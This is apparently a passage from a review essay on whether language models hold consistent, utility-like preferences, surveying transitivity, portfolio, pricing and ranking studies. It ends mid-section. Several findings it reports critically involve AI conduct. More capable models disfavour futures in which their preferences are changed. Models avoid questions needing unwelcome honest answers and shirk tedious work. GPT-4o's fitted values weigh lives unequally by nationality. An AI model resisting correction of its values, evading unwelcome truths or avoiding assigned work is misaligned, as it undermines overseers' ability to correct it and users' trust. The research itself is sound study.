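Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested the transitivity of choices made by ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, half of them base models and half tuned for chat or instructions. They used gambles like those Tversky designed in 1969 to elicit cyclic preferences from people. One set runs from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with three gambles in between. A chooser may favour the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because their odds look almost the same,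 but switch to the safer gamble when comparing the two ends, where the difference in odds is obvious.

Each model saw every pair in both orders, with ten random seeds and six ways of writing the odds and prizes, which made 60,000 choices in all. Song and colleagues tested the resulting percentages against two definitions of transitivity for a chooser whose answers vary:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if the model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time.
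- The mixture model: each time, the model draws one complete ranking at random and answers by it. This requires P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The mixture model, in which every answer comes from a complete ranking, can fail even when the majority choices form no cycle. Suppose a language model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. The majority choices rank A first, B second and C third, but the mixture model requires A to beat C at least 80% of the time.

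For each combination of model, gamble set and format, the researchers computed a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. They counted a violation when the data were more than about three times as likely under a hypothesis that allowed any percentages as under transitivity. Of the 600 tests, 11 showed a violation. Ten were violations of the mixture model and one was of weak stochastic transitivity, the definition that a cycle in the majority choices would break.

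All 11 violations came from tuned models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Song and colleagues suggest that tuning may be responsible, which would fit the earlier evidence that it adds some human biases. But the base models may have passed because their preferences were weak. A model that picks at random chooses each gamble about half the time, as does a model that always picks the first one, once the two orders are combined. Percentages near 50 easily satisfy the mixture model, the definition that consistently fitted the base models best.

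The prompt's format also mattered. The gambles were the same in every format, but six of the 11 violations occurred when the prompt gave the odds as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

### The same portfolio under two labels

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve newer models, all answering without reasoning. On choices among three portfolios, they scored transitivity as the share of cases in which a model that ranked a above b and b above c also ranked a above c. Random answers would score 0.5. Eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1.000. The paper's text gives this as the range for all twelve, but its results table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857, or about one cycle in every seven cases.

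These scores are high partly because of the design. In a third of the comparisons, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, and the open models always chose it. The researchers also averaged the results for each pair over both orders of presentation before looking for cycles, while a client who asks once gets an answer based on only one order.

Order strongly affected choices when the options were identical. Offered the same portfolio as A and as B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite almost always picked the same label. Llama 3.1 8B was the least biased, splitting its choices roughly 58 to 42. This bias is harmless when both labels lead to the same portfolio, because a consistent chooser can break ties in any way. It becomes a problem when it affects choices between different portfolios. Among the seven open models, position decided 14% of the choices that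 traded a higher return against a higher risk, and 42% of those between portfolios designed to be about equally good.

When Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to give an explanation before answering, the estimated effect of position grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, appearing first was worth about 4.5 extra percentage points of return without an explanation and about 14 with one. Reasoning usually reduced the bias on Li and colleagues' exam questions, but those have a correct answer to work out.

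The models also changed their odds of choosing one portfolio over another when a third, worse than both, was added. On a scale where 1 means no change, Gemma 4 scored 0.12, which corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92. The score also falls as a model becomes more decisive, so Llama's higher score doesn't mean it chooses better. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama toward the same attitude to risk but different levels of decisiveness, the score fell from 0.95 for the least decisive copy to 0.86 for the next and 0.50 for the most decisive.

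### A different function for each prompt

The researchers summarised each model's attitude to risk with the function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more caution. They then reworded the prompt. The original began "You have two options for your annual financial portfolio", and a second version began "You are comparing two annual financial portfolios". For Gemma 2, β fell from 0.0079 to 0.0051.

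The change in wording is enough to reverse a choice. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a return of 18% and a standard deviation of 45%. According to the fitted functions, Gemma 2 would pick the cautious portfolio about 75% of the time under the first wording and the risky one about 64% of the time under the second. Its transitivity score was 0.986 with one prompt and 0.890 with the other, so a single ranking explains most of its choices within each wording, but the ranking changes between wordings.

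A budget test that scores each wording separately can completely miss contradictions between wordings. Suppose a model spends everything on the first good under one wording and everything on the second good under another. It scores 1 within each wording. But if the first purchase is made at prices of 2 and 1 and the second at prices of 1 and 2, then at each set of prices the other bundle would have cost half as much as the one the model bought, so the combined score is 0.5. Andrews proposes including several descriptions of each problem in the same test, so that contradictions between them lower the score.

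The role assigned to a model can also matter. Chen and colleagues found no change in GPT-3.5's scores when they told it to act as a decision maker of a particular age, sex, education or ethnic group. But Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave models roles such as biotechnology expert or economist, and according to Andrews this made them violate GARP substantially more often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results also vary between versions of a model. If a company switches to a new version, its choices may therefore fit a different utility function, even if both versions satisfy GARP.

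Developers can also train a model to follow a utility function they choose. Buchanan and Foster trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to be almost indifferent to risk (β = 0.0001) and another to be cautious (β = 0.0045). On portfolios that neither copy had seen in training, the fitted values were 0.00009 and 0.0046. Both copies chose almost evenly between identical portfolios, and their transitivity scores were 1.000 and 0.958. A client could not tell from these scores alone which copy would put their savings into the riskier portfolio.

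## Thousands of paired choices: whether larger models choose more transitively

The budget and portfolio tests compared a few goods at a time. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a single ranking of 500 very different outcomes. Some concern the model itself, such as "You receive a kayak" or "You become a fry cook at McDonald's", and others concern the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. Their paper, *Utility Engineering*, reports that more capable models rank these outcomes with fewer contradictions, and concludes that the models have value systems of their own.

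### From answers to utilities

Each prompt describes two outcomes, asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and allows only "A" or "B" as a reply. The researchers ask each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, at temperature 1, and pool the 20 answers. A model that picks one outcome in 15 of the 20 answers prefers it with probability 0.75.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues test 8,965 of them. They start with random pairs and fit provisional utilities, then mostly choose pairs whose outcomes have similar utilities and have had few comparisons so far. Close pairs are more informative because choices between very unequal outcomes are easy to predict. For example, almost any model will prefer less poverty to an asteroid strike.

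They calculate the utilities with a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². Each time, the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of picking x over y is then

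P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.30, and a horse has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.34. The means differ by 0.6, and the square root of the summed variances is √0.64 = 0.8. The model should therefore pick the kayak with probability Φ(0.75), or about 77%. If both variances were a quarter as large, the same means would give Φ(1.5), or about 93%.

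Under this formula, x beats y more than half the time exactly when μ_x is larger than μ_y. Majority choices therefore follow the order of the means and cannot form a cycle. If a language model mostly picks x over y, y over z and z over x, no set of utilities can predict more than two of those three choices. The researchers test the fitted utilities on randomly chosen pairs held out of the fitting. The share of choices predicted correctly shows how close the language model comes to having a single ranking.

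### What changes with capability

The text of the paper counts 23 models, and its appendix lists 33. All are chat or instruction-tuned models from 2023 and 2024, from Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. None is a reasoning model. The table compares GPT-4o with a program that answers at random, and gives the correlation of each measure with accuracy on the MMLU exam questions across models:

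| | Random answers | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
| Choices that the utilities predict | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |
| Probability of a cycle | 33% | 2.5% | −0.79 |

Confidence is the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular option. Random answers score above 50% because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. The correlation for cycles uses the logarithm of the probability.

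Mazeika and colleagues write that the probability of a cycle drops below 1% in the largest models. For GPT-4o, one of the most capable models they tested, they report a base-10 log probability of −1.61, or about 2.5%. Both figures are far below the probability for random choices.

The paper describes these results as an effect of scale, but its graphs plot them against MMLU accuracy, which measures general capability rather than size. On that measure, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters ranks below Gemma 2 with two billion. Position bias hurts a model on both MMLU and the preference questions, so part of the correlation may come from skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

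### Why decisive answers produce fewer cycles

To estimate the probability of a cycle, the researchers sample sets of three outcomes and work out how likely the choices among them are to run in a circle. Let p, q and r be the probabilities that the model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. If the three answers are independent,

P(cycle) = p·q·r + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r)

with one term for each direction around the circle. Now take a model that ranks x above y above z and answers according to this ranking with probability c on every pair. Then p and q equal c, r equals 1 − c, and the formula simplifies to c(1 − c):

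| How often the model follows its ranking (c) | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cycle | 25% | 24% | 16% | 9% | 1% |

If a model picks the higher-ranked option in each pair 99% of the time instead of 60%, cycles nearly disappear even though its ranking hasn't changed. A drop in cycles may therefore simply mean that models pick the option they rank higher more reliably.

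Firm answers alone do not produce a low figure, though. If chance decided which option the model favoured in each pair, the formula would average 25% however firmly the model answered. GPT-4o's 2.5% is therefore good evidence that its choices follow a ranking. The downward trend across models is weaker evidence that rankings become better ordered, because capability correlates with confidence at least as strongly as it does with fewer cycles. Comparing equally confident models would show whether better ordering or greater confidence explains the trend.

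Mazeika and colleagues do not give their exact formula, but their figure for random answers is 33%, while the formula used here gives 25%. They may have counted cycles among the majority choices, with some rule for ties. That would weaken the effect of firmness but not remove it, because a model that prefers x to y 60% of the time will still produce a tie or a majority for y in about a quarter of all sets of 20 answers.

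*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also reports the link between firmness and transitivity. The models it tested judged which of two summaries was more coherent, which document was more relevant to a query, and in what order the events in a story happened. On all three tasks, models that gave the same answer more reliably when asked again also had fewer cycles.

Liu and colleagues then told ten models to reason step by step before each judgement. The share of five-item sets without a cycle fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task, and stayed the same in the other. When GPT-3.5 judged summaries, the share fell from 82.5% to 63.3%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the standard shifts slightly from one comparison to the next when models write out their reasoning. These were ordinary models prompted to reason, so the result may not hold for models trained to reason.

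### Gambles and burning museums

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine choices between gambles. The usual standard for those choices is expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If $100 has a utility of 0.2 and $0 has a utility of −1.0, a gamble with an even chance of either should have a utility of −0.4.

Mazeika and colleagues added gambles to the list of outcomes and fitted their utilities from paired choices, as they did for the other outcomes. They then measured how far each gamble's utility was from the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. The average error shrank as capability rose (r = −0.87). It also shrank with capability when the prompt gave no probabilities (r = −0.68). For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average utility of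 the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is.

This is a more demanding test than counting cycles. The Thurstonian model estimates the distance between two options' utilities from how reliably the language model picks one option over the other, and these distances need not predict its choices between gambles. The correlations show that the error is smaller in more capable models, but it may still be large enough to allow the inconsistencies that gambles like Kahneman and Tversky's reveal.

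Another test asked whether models value some events as steps towards others. In one of 20 short scenarios, Bob either works hard for a promotion or does not. Hard work leads to promotion 70% of the time and to burnout 30% of the time, while not working for it leads to promotion only 20% of the time. If the model values the first step only for its results, then

U(works hard) = 0.7 · U(promotion) + 0.3 · U(burnout)

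The utilities of more capable models fitted such equations better (r = −0.56 between capability and error). When the researchers put unrealistic probabilities into the equations, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the errors were much larger and no longer fell with capability. This suggests the utilities reflect what the models have learned about cause and effect.

Finally, Mazeika and colleagues asked questions without listing any options, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. They checked whether the answer was the painting with the highest utility in the paired choices. The most capable models named the top-rated option in just over 60% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 36.6%. The match rate rose strongly with capability (r = 0.87), but even the best models often named something they had not rated highest. A match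 also doesn't show that the utility guided the answer. A model may pick a famous painting in paired comparisons and name it in an open question because many people have written about it.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model that chooses the kayak doesn't receive it, so its choice has no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, carry out what they chose. In one experiment, the model chose between two questions like those on the website Quora and then answered the one it chose. In another, it chose between two work tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from real occupations, and started on the one it chose. The researchers stopped the work after 300 tokens, but the model had no information about this limit when it chose.

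The Quora experiment used ten types of question with 20 examples of each, making 900 pairs. The work experiment used nine sectors of the economy with 20 tasks each, making 720 pairs. Wang and colleagues took every set of three items for which they had all three choices and calculated the share in which the choices formed a cycle. They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index because many of the models score close to the maximum on MMLU.

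On Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices (r = −0.67, p < .01). Other measures of capability gave similar correlations, but so did release date (r = −0.69), so it is unclear from these data whether capability or some other change in newer models is responsible.

Position bias complicates the result because Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the two options instead of showing every pair both ways. A model that always picks the first option therefore picks items at random and should produce cycles in about a quarter of the sets. Some models came close to this rate. On work tasks, listing an option first multiplied Llama 3.3 70B's odds of choosing it by 257.

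The researchers repeated the analysis without the models that would choose the option in one position at least 76% of the time when both options were equally attractive. On Quora questions, the correlation among the remaining 14 models was −0.60 (p = .02), but the rank correlation was not significant (−0.43, p = .13). On work tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was only −0.25 (p = .42).

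Given that result, the work tasks provide little evidence that more capable models have more orderly preferences, apart from a decline in position bias. The result doesn't rule out a trend on these tasks, however. Removing the biased models also removed four of the six least capable ones, which narrowed the range of capability. With 13 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.70 to +0.35.

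Wang and colleagues prefer the result with all the models included, arguing that cyclic choices are incoherent whether the cause is position bias or an inconsistent utility function. This is right if the worry is exploitation, since a trader can profit from either kind of cycle. Including all the models is less helpful for deciding whether capable models have better-ordered values, because a model could lose its position bias without any change in what it values.

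Reasoning may also explain part of the trend. The six least capable models answered without reasoning, while the six most capable all reasoned at least when they judged it useful. On the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings, position bias on work tasks averaged 101 points for the reasoning models and 417 for the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that thinking first lets a model consider both options more fully.

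### What the models chose to do

Different models often made similar choices. Most preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and technical work to real estate. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, the odds that a model would choose such a question were about one-sixth as high.

A third experiment let models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures, or writing 20 or 40 crossword clues. For answers of the same length, models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. This difference grew with capability among the nine models that always reason (r = 0.83), but the trend was not significant among the nine that never reason (r = 0.58, p = .10).

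Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that the goals of training do not easily explain them. Developers want models to do tedious work, so they have no reason to train an aversion to it. But people also find sorting words and converting temperatures dull, and have said so in the texts that models learn from. The study included no base models or human participants, so it cannot rule out that the models copied this aversion from people.

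Almost every model most preferred the 20 questions that the researchers labelled "leisure". To create them, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then composed questions that such texts would answer. One asks what is so special about fungi. The models thus favoured similar topics in free writing and in forced choices, which is some evidence that the choices are not just a product of the A-or-B format.

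### From a ranking to values

In arguing for emergent values, Mazeika and colleagues take more confident answers as evidence that preferences are becoming complete, and fewer cycles as evidence that they are becoming transitive. For a finite list of outcomes, complete and transitive preferences guarantee that a utility function exists. The utilities also predict choices about gambles and answers to open questions, so they do more than summarize the original data. The researchers also trained a simple formula to predict utilities from a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance for Llama 3.2 1B but worked well for Llama 3.3 70B.

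The first step confuses decisiveness with completeness. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between every pair therefore already has complete preferences, and becoming more decisive doesn't make them more complete. Mazeika and colleagues call confidence only a proxy and acknowledge that confident preferences could still be random, so the evidence on cycles matters more.

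They also found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another, and suggest that overlapping training text is the cause. If so, a consistent ranking may largely reflect what people write about good and bad outcomes. It could still influence behaviour, but the distinction between having values and repeating the training data would be less sharp.

The concern about these values comes from their content. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare outcomes involving different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

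U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

They then calculated how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another, and found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp((b₂ − b₁)/a). With made-up numbers, if b₂ − b₁ = 0.7, the rate is about 3 to 1 when a is 0.6 and about 10 to 1 when a is 0.3. An extreme rate can therefore mean the model strongly favours one nationality, or that its answers barely respond to the number of lives.

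More capable models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed (r = −0.64 for the researchers' measure of willingness to change). Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show that models actively resist such changes. Training can easily alter the ranking. After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of a simulated assembly of US citizens, its agreement with the assembly on new pairs rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

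### Whether the forced choice creates the preference

A common objection is that the experiment creates the preferences it measures. The prompt requires a model to choose one of two outcomes by letter, so it can't answer that they are equally good or that it has no use for one of them, such as a kayak. The fitting procedure then assigns a utility to every outcome, whether or not the answers reflect preferences.

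The best reply to this is Mazeika and colleagues' comparison with random answers. A utility model can be fitted to any set of answers, but one fitted to random answers does no better than a coin toss at predicting new choices, while one fitted to GPT-4o's answers predicts new choices with 92% accuracy. Thousands of arbitrary answers would almost never fit a single ranking. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities also stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels or put a long software task first.

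This reply shows that the answers have a stable structure, but not that the model cares about the outcomes. A program that scored each sentence by how pleasant its words sound would also produce a perfect ranking and pass the same comparison. Wang and colleagues went further by making models perform the task they chose, so that the choice determined what the model did, but the models still could not refuse both tasks. A ranking that fits one list of options well may also fail when the options change, and in some cases it does.

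Order effects raise a related problem. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. Pooling the two orders gives an even split, which could mean either that the model judges the options equally good or that it has no stable preference. In the second case, pooling hides the evidence of inconsistency.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that always answering "A" indicates indifference when a model has to pick a letter. GPT-4o had clear preferences on either side of indifference, choosing the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. They also found that, for a wide range of models, pooling the orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices.

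The better fit is weaker support than they suggest. Pooling cancels any constant pull towards one letter, so it should improve the predictions whether that pull expresses indifference or is just a habit. A sharper test would offer GPT-4o a choice between the car and $3,500. If it were indifferent between the car and $3,000, the extra $500 should make it choose the money in both orders. If it still answered "A" both times, it would be treating the car as equal to two different sums, which no utility function allows if it prefers the larger sum, as it presumably does.

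## Whether a fitted ranking predicts new choices and behaviour

Raising the $3,000 to $3,500 is one case of a more general test, in which the experimenter improves one option slightly and checks whether the model picks it at least as often as before against the same alternative. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) applied this test to outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They argue that a model with real values should still choose predictably when the options change.

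### Better and worse versions of one outcome

For each outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions by changing the quality of a single feature. Its instructions gave the example of a generator that goes from "poor-quality" to "excellent". After GPT-5.5 checked the results, the researchers kept 100 sets of seven versions, all of which it had put in the intended order.

Each model compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair, with half of the trials in each order. Suppose the other outcome is a kayak. The table uses two sets of percentages with which Ajayi and colleagues illustrate their scoring:

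| How often the generator beats the kayak | 1 (worst) | 2 | 3 | 4 (original) | 5 | 6 | 7 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Fails | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 90% |

The second row fails because version 5, although a better generator than the original, beats the kayak less often. When models see two versions side by side, they nearly always pick the better one, and GPT-5.4 did so 99% of the time. A larger drop in the win rate against the kayak would therefore create a cycle. If the original beat the kayak 60% of the time and version 5 only 40%, the model would prefer the original to the kayak, the kayak to version 5, and version 5 to the original.

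The test is strict because one answer out of 20 can make a row fail. If each answer were drawn independently at the percentages in the first row, more than half of such rows would contain a dip by chance. But the models answered at temperature 0, where repeated answers rarely differ, so chance probably explains a smaller share of the real failures.

Each model produced 3,000 rows. These are the percentages that passed for the six models tested both ways:

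| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. Results from the GPT-5.4 family support this, since Nano with reasoning beat the full GPT-5.4 without it, and Mini beat the full model both with and without reasoning. But reasoning helped two of the other three models only slightly and made the third, GLM-4.5, worse. The researchers also capped GPT-5.4 output at 150 to 200 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the other models, so the large gains in the GPT-5.4 family seem to have come from very brief reasoning.

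Some of those gains may not reflect better-ordered preferences. A model that picks the generator over the kayak every time, whatever its quality, produces a flat row of 100% and passes. Those choices are consistent, but a flat row gives the model little opportunity to fail. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate and the flattest results, with a statistically reliable upward trend in only 58% of its rows when it reasoned. Reasoning also made such trends rarer in all three GPT-5.4 models (from 77% to 66% of rows for the full model). Scoring only the rows with an upward trend would show how much of the improvement remains.

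The evidence against an effect of scale is firmer. Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The GLM-4.5 base model's 10.1% score is less informative, because the researchers read its probabilities directly instead of counting answers. These probabilities almost never tie, so even a tiny drop counts as a failure, while a chat model that gives the same answer 20 times for two versions ties and passes.

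Despite these failures, the models mostly responded to quality in the right direction, though they often made mistakes when comparing neighbouring versions. In 95% of the combinations of model and outcome, knowing which version was on offer improved predictions of choices held out of the fitting. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that contradictions in the training text caused the failures, because pass rates were lowest for religion and personal freedom, on which people disagree, and highest for life and species. This is weak evidence, since religion contributed only one of the 100 outcomes, personal freedom three, and life and species four.

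### One noisy ranking or several rankings

A model could contradict itself because it has one ranking and makes random errors, or because it uses different rankings at different times. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. The models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger US city, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

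Their test uses a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then

P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C)

Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. It should then pick A over C at least 80% of the time, because A leads C by more than B does, and a larger lead should make the choice more reliable. If it picks A over C only 65% of the time, it falls 15 percentage points short, even though its majority choices form no cycle. The weak version of the rule, which Song and colleagues tested on gambles, requires only 50%.

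Random errors alone will produce some shortfalls, so the researchers estimated how large these should be. They calculated each item's average win rate, then fitted a curve that turns the difference between two items' averages into a probability of choosing one over the other. The curve could take any shape as long as it never fell. They used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers from a chooser with one ranking, and compared the average shortfall in the simulations with that in the real answers.

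The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and task. In one case, gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order separately. It was typically about 1 percentage point for gpt-oss-20b on jokes and 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

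Analysing each order separately does not remove position bias, though. Within each order, the item with the lower number in the researchers' list always comes first (or always second). Suppose item 3 is worth one point more than item 2, item 2 is worth one point more than item 1, and being listed first adds 1.5 points. If the lower-numbered item always comes first, item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3, and item 3 beats item 1, so a single ranking with a constant position bias produces a cycle. Combining both orders cancels a constant bias, but the combined data also failed the test, so position bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

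A more serious limitation is that a sensible chooser can break the strong rule. Someone might pick the better of two generators 99% of the time, the ordinary one over a kayak 50% of the time, and the better one over the kayak 65% of the time. The rule requires that last figure to be at least 99%. But a small improvement can decide the choice between two generators and still have little effect on the choice between a generator and a kayak.

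The rule follows from a model with one ranking and random noise only if the noise is the same for every item, though Chawla and colleagues treat it as a consequence of every such model, including Thurstone's. Mazeika and colleagues' version of Thurstone's model gives each outcome its own variance, so it can fit the generator example with a single ranking. Failing the test is therefore evidence against simpler models than theirs. But no single ranking can reproduce a cycle such as the one with the athlete, whatever the variances.

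### How several rankings can produce a cycle

Chawla and colleagues propose an alternative based on voting theory. Suppose a model answers from three rankings, each a third of the time: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each in two thirds of its answers. Each ranking is transitive, but the model's overall preferences form a cycle, as majority votes can.

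They fitted a formula in which the model first draws ranking k with probability π_k and then chooses between items i and j:

P(i over j) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(θ_ik − θ_jk)))

Here θ_ik is the score of item i in ranking k, and α_k is the chance that the model picks at random instead of by score. The formula allows up to five rankings. The researchers count how many a model uses by weighting each ranking by how often it occurs. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while two that occur 90% and 10% of the time count as about 1.4.

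If several rankings caused the violations, models with more rankings should generally have larger ones. The results for the car dilemmas show no such pattern:

| | Effective number of rankings | Excess shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 8.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 9.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 7.8 |

The first column comes from the combined data, and the second is the median over the separate wordings and orders. Gemma 4 failed the test for a single ranking even though the fit found only one, so several rankings cannot explain its failure, but unequal noise might. The highest count is uncertain because, in simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

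The better evidence for several rankings comes from pairs left out of the fitting, where the formula often predicted choices more accurately than a single ranking with the same kind of noise. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities. The researchers did not test the formula against a single ranking whose items have unequal noise, which would be the fairest comparison.

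Several rankings can come from confusion about a fact rather than from several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, put Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. Different values are a more natural explanation for the car dilemmas, where people's votes also split into several rankings. The most common of these, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women, and another, with a weight of 26%, protected doctors and executives at their expense. Gemma 4's single ranking resembled the most common human one.

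### Prices that do not add up

An AI agent that shops for somebody may need to estimate what that person would pay. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such estimates are consistent with one another. Here the model judges somebody else's preferences rather than its own, but the same problem arises, because an agent that turns the estimates into a utility function assumes that such a function exists.

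Six models read a short description of a person, such as someone who mainly wants a cheap fare but would pay a little for a shorter trip. The researchers then asked two kinds of question, each in a separate call. For the first kind, the model gave the most the person would pay for an item. For the second, it saw two priced offers and said how much to raise or lower the second price to make the person indifferent between them.

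Suppose a model answers that the person would pay at most $300 for a slow flight and $400 for a fast one. If the slow flight costs $280 and the fast one $350, the person gains $20 from the first and $50 from the second. The model should therefore answer that the fast flight could cost $30 more. In general, for an item x at price p and an item y at price q, the second kind of answer should be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

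where U is the most the person would pay. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person whatever they buy.

The researchers put 300 questions to each model, 15 times each. For every type of purchase and every description of a person, they gave each item whatever dollar value made the average answers fit best. The table shows the typical error that remained (the root mean square), as a percentage of the listed prices:

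| | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1 | 2.0 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 19.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0 | 3.2 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9 | 6.1 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0 | 2.8 | 44.9 |

Five models failed the statistical test for a single utility function in all nine combinations of purchase and person. Qwen failed in only four, but it may not be the most consistent model, because its errors on hotels were the largest. Its answers to the same question probably varied more than the other models' did, which makes a contradiction harder to detect.

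The contrast between hotels and the rest comes partly from the design. For each person, the flight questions gave 38 average answers, and the researchers could adjust 19 values to fit them. The hotel questions gave 23 answers, but the researchers could adjust only three values, one for each star rating, which made those answers much harder to fit closely. The hotel offers also included odd ones, such as a half-star room at $1,000 a night, for which a model has few real prices to use as a guide.

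Most errors on flights and apartments were small enough that an agent would usually still choose the same offer. Of 48 pairs of offers, between one and six per model showed a statistically clear reversal, in which the model's maximum prices implied a preference for one offer but it chose the other in a direct comparison. In those cases, a shopping agent's choice would depend on whether its developer had programmed it to ask for maximum prices or for a direct comparison.

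Breaking a comparison into steps made the results worse. The researchers split four changes, such as a longer flight, into 2 to 16 smaller steps and added up the answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the sum differed from the direct answer by 8% of the price with two steps and by 36% with 16. A model would produce errors like these if it rarely gave answers below a few dollars, however small the change.

Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people's stated prices also depend on how an interviewer asks. The study's results therefore cannot show that models are less consistent than the users they represent.

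### Offering models what they prefer

All these studies compare one set of answers with another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether a model works harder for outcomes it favours.

They first fitted rankings for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The ranked outcomes were policies, or numbers of people or animals saved from death. The rankings predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944. Some of these predictions are easy, because almost any chooser would rather save 1,000 people than one. But accuracy was still 0.921 for the policies, which have no such numbers.

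The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcome.

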